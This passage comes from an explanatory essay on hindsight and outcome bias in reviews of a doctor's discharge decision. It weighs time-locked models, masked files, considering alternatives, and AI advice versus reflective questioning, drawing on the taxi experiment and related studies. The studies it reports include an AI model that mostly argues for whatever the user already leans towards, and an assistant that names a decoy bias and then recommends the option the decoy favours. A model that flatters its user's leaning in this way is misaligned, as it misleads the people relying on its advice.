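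An ordinary hospital patient's case won't be in a model's training data, and a redacted file hides his outcome. But medical knowledge gained after the decision can still skew the model's estimate. Suppose researchers showed, a year after the man's discharge, that the pattern on his tracing is an early sign of a heart attack. A model trained after that discovery would give the pattern more weight than any doctor could have on the night of the discharge.

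### Keeping later knowledge out of the model

The simplest remedy is to use a model whose knowledge cutoff precedes the event. For a review a few weeks after a discharge, the hospital's current assistant probably has an early enough cutoff. Older events would require an older model, but older models are weaker, and a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Models that anyone can download are safer to rely on because the hospital can keep a copy.

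Internet search can undo the protection. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches superforecasters, mentions that search engines can attach wrong dates to articles, so a search limited to dates before an event can return pages written after it. In one forecasting system, the developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. If an assistant reads 50 results and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one reveals later information is 56% (1 − 0.9835⁵⁰). The assistant should work without search, or from a folder of documents that someone has checked.

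A time-locked model, trained only on text written before a fixed date, goes further because its builders control all its training text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve of them for *DATEDGPT*, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Later knowledge can still enter during the second stage of training, which teaches a model to answer questions, because developers normally use example answers written by people or by newer models. Yan and colleagues had a newer model write the examples using only words from a document of the right year and neutral connecting words, and a program rejected any example that broke this rule.

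The resulting models are clean but not very capable. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards, and needed about 2,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the models whose scores the paper lists got between 23% and 24% right, while guessing would get 25%. Such models are too weak to help a reviewer judge how dangerous a heart tracing looked.

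*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar series of models, with yearly cutoffs from 1999, and reports the same trade-off. An automatic judge preferred these models' answers to those of a small ordinary model only 13% to 17% of the time. To check for leaks, the researchers asked each version to complete a list of American presidents, and none correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. This is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since the models also got wrong 16 of the 83 presidents they should have known.

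Time-locked models may be more useful for measuring how much later knowledge affects a model's answers. Yan and colleagues had their models judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. When the model came from the year before each headline, a verdict more favourable by a typical amount was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the newest model judged all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. Knowledge of later events made the forecasts look about a sixth better than they were. A reviewer could make the same comparison by putting a question like hers to a version from before the event and one from after it. If the answers differ consistently, later knowledge affects answers to this kind of question, and she can be more sceptical of a larger model's estimate.

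Yearly cutoffs are also a problem when a decision and its outcome fall in the same year. Only the previous year's version is sure to exclude the outcome, but it lacks months of information the decision-maker had when he decided, so it will tend to understate what he could have foreseen.

Removing names and dates from the file takes less work, but it can fail when the model already knows the case, which is when it's needed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a furniture company's conference call with every name, number, place and date masked, and the model still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft in all of their masked transcripts. A reviewer can check for this by asking the model to guess which case a masked file describes. The model is unsuitable if it guesses correctly, but it may still know the case if it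 guesses wrong, because it might recognise the case from a differently worded question.

Training a model further to make it forget an event has the same weakness. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the model's answers whether the training removed the information or only suppressed it.

### Obvious inventions in patent law

Patent examiners have long faced a similar problem to decision reviewers. An invention deserves a patent only if it wasn't obvious, and examiners have to judge this after reading the solution, when many inventions look easy. At the European Patent Office, they ask whether a "skilled person" would have found the solution obvious at the priority date, usually the date of the first application. This imaginary practitioner has average ability and access to everything published before that date. Examiners first work out what technical problem the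 invention solves, and phrase it without pointing to the solution.

*Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, considers whether a language model could take on part of the skilled person's role. The European Patent Office's appeal boards rejected the idea for ChatGPT in two decisions, T 1193/23 and T 206/22, because its answers depend on how the question is worded, rest on unknown training data and don't reflect what people knew at the priority date. An archived model overcomes the last objection. For example, Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and anyone can download it, so it could be run today on an application filed after its release, and its training data would contain nothing from after the filing date.

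The question put to the model can still reflect hindsight. Gierse and colleagues point out that nobody could have asked Llama 2 about the technical problem at the priority date, because the patent office formulates that problem only after seeing the invention. A hospital reviewer faces the same difficulty when she asks an archived model how likely a patient was to have a heart attack, because she picked that danger out of many only after it happened. The doctor had to judge whether the patient could safely go home, and the reviewer should ask the model the same question.

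Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Gierse and colleagues also ask how many runs an examiner would need, and whether a single run that finds the solution is enough to call that solution obvious. This variation is easier to handle when the model estimates a probability, because a reviewer can run it twenty times and report the average and the spread.

They also expect that the bar for a patent could rise significantly if patent offices come to assume that skilled people use AI. Reviews of doctors face a similar risk if they rely on a model that can detect patterns no doctor would notice, because doctors could not meet that standard. The most direct way to learn what colleagues would have foreseen is to give several of them the redacted file and collect their estimates. Similarly, in the lawsuit over the missed fractures, 31 radiologists read the disputed scan without knowing why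 it mattered.

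## Considering alternatives and other possible outcomes

A reviewer who has worked out the foresight probability may still feel that the heart attack was bound to happen, and for many events she will have no base rate to correct that feeling. To counter it, psychologists most often recommend writing down reasons why the result could have been different, a technique known as considering the opposite. In the invented case, the reviewer would explain how a man with the same symptoms, blood test and heart tracing could have gone home and stayed well, and only then estimate the risk.

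### Why other outcomes drop out of mind

People who learn a result look for its causes. Fischhoff and Beyth argued in 1974 that this search makes the facts that fit the result more prominent, until they form a coherent explanation, while facts that pointed elsewhere fade. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes an experiment that recorded people's thoughts about a company's shares. The thoughts mostly fitted what people had heard about the share price, whether it had risen or fallen.

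Roese and Vohs also draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who pointed out that people thinking about the future accept that one cause can have many effects and one effect many causes, but when they look back at a known result, they tend to settle on a single chain of causes. Someone who has heard about the heart attack therefore connects it to the flagged tracing and overlooks the many flagged tracings that were not followed by one.

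Asking reviewers to consider the opposite should work better than telling them to ignore the result, because they can think of other possible outcomes without having to forget what happened.

### Experiments with students, clinicians and judges of auditors

Slovic and Fischhoff tested in 1977 whether considering alternative outcomes reduces hindsight bias. Participants read descriptions of scientific experiments. Some learned the results, while others considered the same results as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and expected them to recur if someone repeated the experiment. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that this bias shrank but did not disappear when participants who knew the results first had to explain how the opposite could have happened. A 2021 replication with 608 participants found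 the same bias (*d* = 0.40), according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, but that result does not show that explaining the opposite outcome reduces the bias.

In 1988, Arkes and colleagues ran a study that was closer to a hospital review. They gave neuropsychologists a patient's symptoms and several competing diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, then told them which diagnosis was correct. Some of them also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true, which reduced hindsight bias but did not remove it. The task is a good model for the invented case because these clinicians had to explain how the same facts could fit a different diagnosis.

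Lowe and Reckers found in 1994 that presenting alternative outcomes reduced the bias of jurors who assessed an auditor after a bankruptcy. Narsa (2010), in *Strategi Mitigasi Bias Hindsight Evaluator dalam Keputusan Auditor Independen*, ran a similar experiment with 128 Indonesian law students, who stood in for inexperienced judges. They read about an auditor who had let a struggling toy manufacturer keep its old stock on the books at full value. One group did not learn what happened next, while the other three learned that the company later faced bankruptcy proceedings.

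Students in one of those three groups also received two alternative outcomes, rated how likely each had been, and then added others of their own. Another group read about the people who would have suffered if the auditor had decided differently. All the students rated two of the auditor's decisions from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 10 (very appropriate).

| What the students knew | Decision about the old stock | Decision about the company's survival |
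|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 4.75 | 5.03 |
| Bankruptcy proceedings | 3.34 | 3.63 |
| Bankruptcy proceedings and alternative outcomes | 4.53 | 4.81 |
| Bankruptcy proceedings and harm to others from a different decision | 4.47 | 4.78 |

The alternatives accounted for about 84% of the drop in both ratings, and the remaining drop was not statistically significant. However, each group had only 32 students. They rated decisions without estimating probabilities, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the alternatives reduced hindsight bias, outcome bias or both.

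Real judges may respond differently. In 1997, Anderson and colleagues tested whether considering alternative outcomes reduces bias in professional judges. Roese and Vohs count the study as a success, but Gordon and Narsa both report that considering alternative outcomes had no effect. Reading about the harm that a different decision would have done to others did reduce the judges' bias. Gordon mentions the researchers' speculation that judges resist hypothetical results because they are so used to reasoning backwards from actual ones.

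The reviewer also has to produce specific alternatives. In 1995, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Of those who did not know whether a flood had happened, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Of those who knew it had, 57% found the city negligent. Among people who knew about the flood but were also warned about hindsight bias, the figure was 56%, according to the essay *Hindsight bias*. Gordon describes the warning as a request to consider other outcomes, and concludes that the request fails unless people write the outcomes down.

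A 2023 study by Munnich and colleagues is harder to interpret. In two experiments, they asked 112 online workers and 166 psychology students about four published studies. Some participants knew only the results, some also had an explanation for them, and some had neither. All of them explained how each study could have turned out differently. Those who knew the results showed little hindsight bias in either experiment. Munnich and colleagues suspect that explaining the alternative removed the bias, but no group skipped this step, so the bias may have been weak with these materials.

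Gordon calls considering alternatives the most consistently successful of the remedies that work on how people think, although Guilbault and colleagues' pooled result for such remedies was not significant. A reviewer can reasonably expect it to remove part of the bias some of the time, so it can't replace hiding the outcome.

### When the exercise backfires

Trying to list many alternatives can increase hindsight bias, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). They gave 79 students Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas and told most of them who had won. Some of these students then had to list two ways in which the other side could have won, and others had to list ten. Finally, all of them estimated the chance they would have given the actual winner if they had not known the result.

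Students who had not heard who won put the winner's chances at 48.3% on average. Among students who knew the winner, the average was 58.2% for those who listed no alternatives, 54.3% for those who listed two, and 68.0% for those who tried to list ten. Trying to list ten alternatives doubled the bias, from about 10 points to about 20. An earlier experiment with 56 students produced a similar pattern.

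Sanna and colleagues attribute this to the effort of listing alternatives. Students who had to list ten rated the task 6 out of 7 for difficulty, while those who had to list two rated it 3. The students who listed ten apparently concluded that there could not have been many other possible outcomes if they were so hard to think of. Students who found the task harder also thought the actual result had been more likely.

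*Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up study, supports this explanation. People listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have ended differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty of coming up with them on their own lack of knowledge. For them, the longer list tended to reduce the bias.

Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three alternatives. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. In the 2002 experiment, students who listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from those who listed none, so the short list avoided the backfire but did not clearly reduce the bias. Each group had only about 20 students. Sanna and Schwarz also co-wrote all six papers that Roese and Vohs cite for the effect of difficulty on hindsight bias.

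The alternatives should also be easy to believe. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Hirt and colleagues on basketball league predictions. Imagining a different strong team winning made predictions less biased, but imagining a weak team winning helped less. The effect appeared only in people who enjoy thinking hard. For the man with chest pain, "it was a strained muscle and it healed" is a better alternative than a rare disease with the same symptoms.

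### Other outcomes and other decisions

Two kinds of counterfactual can have opposite effects on a reviewer. A counterfactual outcome is another result that the same decision could have had, such as "he might have stayed well after going home." A counterfactual decision is another choice and the result it might have had, such as "if only the doctor had admitted him."

Roese and Olson found in 1996 that thinking about what might have been can increase hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs explain when this happens, using the example of an athlete who loses a match. Thinking that she could have won makes the loss seem less inevitable. Thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder also gives a cause for the loss, so it makes more sense and seems more predictable.

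The same applies to "if only he had admitted him". Most people who think this will also conclude that the man had a heart attack at home because the doctor discharged him, and will see the discharge as the moment when everything went wrong. A reviewer can check each alternative by reversing it. If the reversed sentence is a satisfying explanation of the heart attack, the alternative belongs later in the review.

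A reviewer can't judge a choice without comparing it with the others available. She should make the comparison after estimating the foresight probability, and include the downside of admitting every flagged patient, keeping 98 healthy people in hospital for every 12 heart attacks. The same kind of information reduced bias in Narsa's students and in the professional judges, who read about the people a different decision would have harmed.

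Gordon doubts that a full analysis of the options would reduce hindsight bias, because reviewers who know the result are likely to use the extra detail to support it unless someone explicitly tells them to look for reasons against it. She cites a 1981 experiment in which Pennington found more hindsight bias after a long description of an event than after a short one.

### When an assistant writes the list

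An assistant can produce ten plausible alternatives in seconds. None of the experiments described so far gave human reviewers alternatives written by AI, so what follows is inferred from studies in which people wrote their own lists or received them from researchers. The next section covers a relevant experiment with an advising chatbot.

Long lists backfired because people struggled to think of alternatives and concluded that other outcomes were rare. A reviewer who reads ten alternatives written by an AI assistant avoids that struggle, but she may also lose the benefit of thinking them up. Narsa's result is mildly reassuring because the students received two ready-made alternatives. However, they also rated them and added their own, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading alone would have been enough.

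People can find an explanation they are given more persuasive than one they come up with themselves. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which people read about someone who overslept on an important day. Those who also read a plausible reason, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm, were less surprised than those who had to invent one. An assistant's explanations of how other outcomes might have happened could therefore help a reviewer take those outcomes seriously. The same effect is a reason not to let the assistant begin with a fluent account of how the heart attack came about, which would make the heart attack seem less surprising too.

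A long list that costs no effort may cause the opposite error and make the actual outcome seem too unlikely. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes how. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of one description, A, against another, B, is

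P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Splitting a general description into specific cases usually increases its total support, because the cases remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them more vivid. "He stays well" therefore has less support than a list of the ways in which he could stay well.

Suppose the reviewer in the invented case gives "heart attack" a support of 1 and "no heart attack" a support of 4, which yields her original estimate of one in five. The assistant then replaces "no heart attack" with separate explanations, such as a strained muscle or indigestion, each with a support of 3.

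| Alternatives on the assistant's list | Total support for "no heart attack" | Her estimate for the heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, only "no heart attack" | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 14% |
| 5 | 15 | 6% |
| 10 | 30 | 3% |
| 20 | 60 | 1.6% |

Her estimate falls from 20% to 1.6%, although she has learned nothing new about the patient. Five alternatives would happen to bring it close to 7%, the risk for a flagged patient whose tracing looks normal to the doctor, and ten would bring it below half that. If the assistant instead lists many ways a heart attack could develop, her estimate rises in the same way. Whoever decides the length of each list can therefore influence the verdict.

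A long list of alternatives probably has opposite effects depending on whether the reviewer writes it or reads it. If she struggles to write ten alternatives, the heart attack can seem more inevitable, but if she reads ten, it can seem more like a fluke. No experiment described here compares the two directly.

If the hospital has data on how often each diagnosis occurs, the assistant can solve this problem by listing frequencies. Of 100 patients like the man in the invented case, two have a heart attack. Of the other 98, perhaps 50 have a strained muscle, 30 have indigestion and 18 have something else. The assistant can split the 18 into more diagnoses without changing the total of 98 or the two heart attacks. The list then helps the reviewer understand the base rate instead of distracting from it. Without frequencies, a limit of two or three alternatives is sensible for lists written by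 AI too.

The reviewer could write two alternatives herself before asking the assistant for one or two she missed, which keeps some of the benefit of her own effort. The assistant's alternatives should come from a new session that is given only the redacted file and a question such as "What could happen to this patient over the next month?" Because the assistant isn't asked for alternatives to the heart attack in that session, it would list a heart attack as one possibility among several.

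She should also check the assistant's reasons against the file before building on them. In a 1980 experiment that Munnich and colleagues describe, people explained data showing that risk-taking made firefighters better or worse at their work. They kept believing the conclusion even after the researchers revealed that the data were fake. If the assistant invents an earlier episode of muscle pain and the reviewer works it into her reasoning, correcting it later may not fully undo the effect.

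### Asking the assistant for several estimates

Considering the opposite can also improve a person's own estimates. In an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig, people answered factual questions, considered how they might be wrong and then answered again. According to Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, averaging the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as when people simply answered twice. A person could also ask an assistant for several estimates at once and average them.

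Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared asking models for one probability with asking for five, each with a weight for how likely the model rated that estimate. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, they estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one estimate. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. The five estimates come from a single answer, so they are not independent opinions.

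The hindsight test used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated the probability of an outcome before learning whether it had happened, and also after learning that it had, with an instruction to set this knowledge aside. Fischhoff's students had raised their estimates in this condition, but four of the six model set-ups lowered theirs, by at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. When Jhang removed the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher than with it.

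These models may have overcorrected. In a review, that would make the outcome look less foreseeable than it was. But the situations come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, and Jhang does not identify a cause. The situations contain no decision to judge, so the test does not measure outcome bias.

Asking for five estimates had no consistent effect. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high-effort setting, it raised the estimates made after learning the outcome by about 4.5 points relative to those made before. Jhang also told the models what had happened and asked how likely it was, where the right answer is close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the error by 10.7 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across all the biases he studied, 11 of 45 planned tests confirmed an effect, but only the increase in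 gpt-oss-120b's error was clearly larger than the minimum he had defined in advance as meaningful.

In a later experiment, asking the models to attach weights to their estimates increased their errors by 2 to 4 points on three measures. Jhang averaged the estimates both with and without those weights, and the errors differed by less than 0.1 points. The increase therefore came from having the models write the weights.

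On problems that require Bayes' rule, most models were almost exactly right with a single answer when the question stated the rates clearly, and giving five estimates made Claude Sonnet 5.5 about one point less accurate. An assistant reviewing a decision should therefore calculate the 11% once if it has the base rate and the tool's two flagging rates. If it doesn't have such figures, separate runs are a better measure of how much its judgment varies than five estimates in one answer, because the runs don't influence one another.

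### Asking the assistant whether it could be wrong

Hills proposes a simpler prompt, which is to ask the model "Could you be wrong?" after it answers. In one test on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, he asked about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less often or less happily when they have more options. The model explained the effect, gave evidence for it and suggested how to avoid it. It mentioned the controversy over the effect only after the follow-up question. An analysis of 50 experiments had found that the effect was virtually zero on average.

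In another case, the model answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of an organ that doesn't exist. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it pointed out that the disease appeared to be fictional. He ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and other models behaved in much the same way.

These are demonstrations, not a controlled test, and none involves hindsight bias. Hills chose questions on which the first answer was biased or incomplete, so he could not measure how often the prompt makes a model doubt a good answer. In the two printed replies that directly address whether the model could be wrong, it begins by agreeing that it could. If an assistant agrees every time, its agreement doesn't help the reviewer tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

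The prompt is still useful for finding facts that she can check. Suppose the assistant has concluded that the doctor was right to override the flag, and she asks whether it could be wrong. If it replies that it had assumed the doctor opened the tracing himself, she can look at the log, but a reply that medical judgments are always uncertain, with nothing more specific, gives her no reason to change her estimate.

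## Asking an assistant for advice or questions before the verdict

Before the reviewer writes her verdict on the discharge, she can ask the assistant what it thinks of the decision, or have it question her until she has thought the decision through herself. Advice worked better than questions in what seems to be the only published experiment to compare the two on outcome bias, although questions seem safer because they leave the judgment to her.

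### The taxi experiment

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gives the full results of a study by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that studies behaviour and how to change it. In August 2025, the team gave 3,793 British and American adults several short problems that tend to mislead people, including one on outcome bias.

Participants imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport. A very accurate app showed that 15% of drivers arrive late on the express route and 11% on the industrial route, and the driver took the industrial route. Half of the participants read that the passenger caught the flight. The others read that the taxi got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed it. Everyone then chose a route for the next airport run.

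The industrial route is the better choice in both versions, because one late journey hardly changes a rate based on many. If 11% of 1,000 earlier journeys were late, another late one raises the rate to 11.1%. The rate would rise above 15% only if the app had counted about 21 journeys or fewer.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three could exchange up to ten messages with Pip, an assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the optional group, people could click a button to send a ready-written request, "Can you help me with this question?", or answer without Pip. In the advice group, they had to send at least one message before answering. Pip's instructions for both groups contained the whole problem, including what had happened to the passenger, and allowed it to give its best guess.

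People in the reflection group also had to send a message, but Pip had instructions to withhold the answer and ask open questions, such as what the person was assuming or how the problem would look from someone else's point of view.

The published regression table can be used to estimate the share of each group that chose the worse route. The table starts from 65.15% and lists how much each condition adds or subtracts. For people in the advice group whose passenger missed the flight, it subtracts 34.55 points, which leaves about 31%. These shares are approximate because the regression also adjusts for characteristics such as age and income.

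The table's label for the two outcomes appears to be reversed. As printed, it would mean that people avoided the express route after missing a flight on the industrial one, which contradicts the written results. The shares below use the corrected label.

| Group | Chose the worse route after a missed flight | Chose it after a caught flight | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 33% | 32 |
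| Optional assistant | 58% | 32% | 26 |
| Compulsory advice | 31% | 20% | 10 |
| Compulsory reflection | 66% | 41% | 25 |

Compulsory advice reduced the gap by 22 points, far more than chance would explain, but the remaining 10-point gap was also statistically significant. The smaller reductions in the other two groups were not significant.

People in the optional group may never have seen any advice. If the advice helped those who asked for it as much as it helped the advice group, only about a quarter of the optional group asked. A hospital that only makes an assistant available could have the same problem, especially if the reviewers who are most certain that the doctor was careless see the least need to ask.

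The reflection group's gap is smaller than the 32 points without AI only because its members did worse than people without AI after a caught flight, and no better after a missed one. Assuming equal numbers of people saw each outcome, about 53% of the group chose the worse route, compared with 49% without AI and 26% with compulsory advice. An assistant can therefore narrow the gap without improving judgment.

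A third of the people without AI chose the worse route even after a smooth journey. Outcome bias can't explain that, since the good result favoured the route they rejected. They may have preferred motorways or misread the percentages. Advice reduced these errors too, so not all of its benefit came from reducing outcome bias.

### Whether the result applies to reviewers

Participants chose their own next route rather than judging someone else's decision, so the experiment offers only indirect evidence that advice would make reviewers' judgments fairer. Someone can think a driver chose sensibly and still want to avoid the road where a passenger missed a flight. The experiment also provides no evidence about hindsight bias, because the app gave everyone the probabilities.

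The problem had a right answer, which anyone could check by comparing 11% with 15%. Risks are seldom so clear in a hospital file. Before an assistant could give equally solid advice in the invented case, someone would have to work out the 7% risk for a flagged patient whose tracing looked normal to the doctor, and the hospital would have to set a threshold for acceptable risk.

Another problem in the experiment shows how much the assistant's benefit can depend on its supplying the answer. After seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000, people guessed how many babies are born in the United States each day. Without AI, the median guess was about 24,000 higher among those who saw 50,000. Compulsory advice, which could include the true figure of about 9,900, almost eliminated this gap. The gap stayed nearly as large when the assistant asked reflective questions, which could not include the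 figure.

Many participants also left early. Without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% of the optional group, 70% of the advice group and 65% of the reflection group. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, and the compulsory chats lengthened the typical session from six minutes to almost ten. People who finished were younger and had higher incomes than those who left, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

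The researchers used Lee bounds to estimate how much this could matter. This method takes the group that lost fewer people and removes those whose removal would change the result most. A simplified calculation shows how it works. About a quarter of the people who finished without AI would presumably have left if they had been required to chat. Suppose they all chose the express route after a missed flight and the industrial route after a caught one. Without them, 53% would choose the express route after a missed flight and 44% after a caught one, a gap of 9 points, no larger than the gap with advice.

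That would require every person who left to be completely swayed by the outcome, which is unlikely. The result also held when the researchers included everyone who had answered the taxi question, even if they left later. The gap was then about 29 points without AI and 11 with advice. But this check excludes people who left before the question, so the true effect could be noticeably smaller than 22 points.

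Nobody tested whether the benefit for outcome bias lasted without the assistant, but the researchers did test this for sunk costs, the tendency of people to stick with something because they have already paid for it. Compulsory advice reduced that effect from 29 to 16 points when people chose between a hotel room they had booked and a better, free library room. When they later faced a similar choice about a cinema ticket without AI, the groups did not differ significantly. If outcome bias works the same way, a hospital would have to use the assistant in every review, because reviewers would not learn to avoid the bias on their own.

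An assistant can also recognise a bias and still give advice shaped by it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), which summarises the experiment, describes an example from a problem about magazine subscriptions. Half of the participants saw an extra option, known as a decoy, that cost the same as the most expensive one but was clearly worse. Pip correctly explained that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive option, then called that option the most logical choice.

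According to the regression table, adding the decoy lowered the share choosing the cheap subscription from 78% to 68% without AI, and from 85% to 55% with compulsory advice. An assistant that warns a reviewer about outcome bias and then calls the discharge careless could be showing the same bias, and the warning might make its verdict more convincing.

### Why questions did so little

No later experiment seems to have tested whether AI advice reduces outcome or hindsight bias in people who judge someone else's decision. But several newer studies that compare ways of advising people help explain why Pip's questions failed.

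In the broadest study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and estimating probabilities. People first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with one instructed to be more flattering, or had no chat, before making their decision.

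The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Among 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chats to drive people further apart.

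How much people converged was unrelated to the number of questions the AI asked or the time they spent chatting. They converged more when the AI stated more facts and when opposing arguments made up a larger share of what it raised. Conlon and Schwardmann did not control what each chat contained, so these are correlations. These correlations suggest that people benefited more from new information than from a pause to think.

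In the taxi problem, people already had both percentages. Pip's advice probably added the argument that one bad journey doesn't change them. The open questions left people to find that argument themselves, and some of the suggested questions could have led them away from it. For example, Pip's instructions recommended asking, "What does your own experience tell you about this?" For someone who has just imagined missing a flight, that question draws attention to the outcome.

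Reflecting on a case has also failed to reduce doctors' outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, Dutch supervisors marked trainees about one point lower after a bad result. They then wrote down what each trainee had done well and badly, and marked the trainee again without looking at their first mark. The gap did not change. Nearly all their comments (97%) were about the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, so a written justification that discusses only the reasoning does not show that the mark is free of outcome bias.

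Yet questions can help in other settings. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Chi et al., 2026) mentions an earlier study in which people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI model phrased its explanations as questions. Such a question gives people a specific point to check, unlike an invitation to consider another perspective.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that discussion groups also did better when a language model facilitated them. Fifty-two of the 92 groups with a facilitator (57%) reached the correct decision, compared with 15 of the 46 without one (33%). The odds of a correct decision were about 2.7 times as high with a facilitator, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.6. Hospital committees also decide in groups, so they might benefit more from facilitation than a single reviewer would from reflective questions.

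Pip's questions did affect how people answered two moral dilemmas in the consultancy's experiment. In the first, you can save five people from a runaway train by switching it to a track where it kills one person. In the second, you can save them by pushing a man off a bridge into the train's path. Most people accept switching the train but reject pushing the man. Among those who saw the switching dilemma first, the reflection group answered the two more consistently than people without AI. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that the questions made people notice what the dilemmas had in common.

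A reviewer also needs to be consistent, so an assistant could ask her, "Would you give this mark if the man had stayed well?" But she may sincerely say yes and be wrong, like the students in Baron and Hershey's first experiment who were sure they had ignored the outcome. A stronger check would be to show her the marks she gave to similar discharges that ended well, because she would have to explain any difference.

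### What to ask for, and in what order

These results suggest that the assistant should answer the parts of a review that have a right answer and ask specific questions about the rest. In the invented case, it could compare the 7% risk with the hospital's threshold, then ask the reviewer which unsettled fact about the doctor's conduct the heart attack might help settle. The reviewer would still judge whether the doctor examined the man carefully enough.

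The assistant could also explain its answer by comparing it with the answer people usually give. Chi et al. mention research showing that such explanations can improve people's decisions. For example, the assistant might write that people who hear about the heart attack often take the flag as a clear warning, but that about eight in nine flagged patients stay well. The reviewer would then see the common error alongside the evidence against it.

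A direct recommendation may also change how much evidence a reviewer requires. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an experiment with 290 people that compared an AI that recommended an answer with a hypothesis-driven one that presented evidence for and against possible answers. Both groups performed equally well, but people who received recommendations required less evidence, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

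How much evidence a reviewer requires matters even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 discharges, of which 20 were careless. One reviewer identifies 14 of those 20 and wrongly blames eight careful doctors. Another needs less evidence, identifies 18 and wrongly blames 12. Each makes 14 errors, but the second blames four more careful doctors. That might be acceptable in a learning review in order to find more problems, but it should not be in a disciplinary hearing.

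Even a helpful analysis can lead some people to a wrong answer. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) recorded people's answers before and after they read an AI's analysis. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but some people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their written reasons show that some deferred to the AI as an expert, while others changed their minds because the analysis made a possible bad outcome stand out. An analysis of the discharge that describes at length what an untreated heart attack does to a patient could have the same effect, even if every statement in it is true.

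The reviewer should therefore write down a provisional verdict before she consults the assistant, so that others can see what its advice changed. She should not tell the assistant that verdict, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that the AI mostly offers arguments for whatever a person already thinks. She should also give it only the redacted file. Pip's advice helped even though it had been told what happened to the passenger, but that problem stated the risks exactly. When an assistant has to estimate the risk from a hospital file, the result could influence its advice more.

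### Testing an assistant with swapped endings

A hospital can test whether its own assistant helps by giving reviewers the same files with different endings. It would take redacted files on past discharges and write two versions of each, identical except that the patient stays well in one and has a heart attack in the other. Each file should also include the patient's risk and the doctor's reasons, so that the ending adds no evidence about the decision.

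The hospital then randomly divides the reviewers into four groups, which receive the good or the bad ending, with or without the assistant. The assistant's effect is the outcome gap without it minus the gap with it. If the gap without the assistant were 0.78 points, as in the large American survey of the bypass story, an assistant that halved the bias would reduce the gap to 0.39 points.

The hospital should require reviewers in the groups with the assistant to consult it, and should count every reviewer in their assigned group. Dropping the reviewers who found the assistant tiresome could mislead the hospital, just as ignoring the missing third of the advice group could mislead a reader of the taxi experiment. The hospital should therefore collect at least one mark from each reviewer before the assistant appears. Reviewers without the assistant should also give two marks, since writing down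 a first verdict may change the final one.

Some of the files should describe decisions that a panel judged clearly poor without knowing the endings. An assistant that persuades reviewers to approve everything would reduce the outcome gap to zero, and only the poor decisions would reveal the problem. The opposite danger appeared in the taxi experiment, where the reflection group's gap narrowed as its answers got worse.

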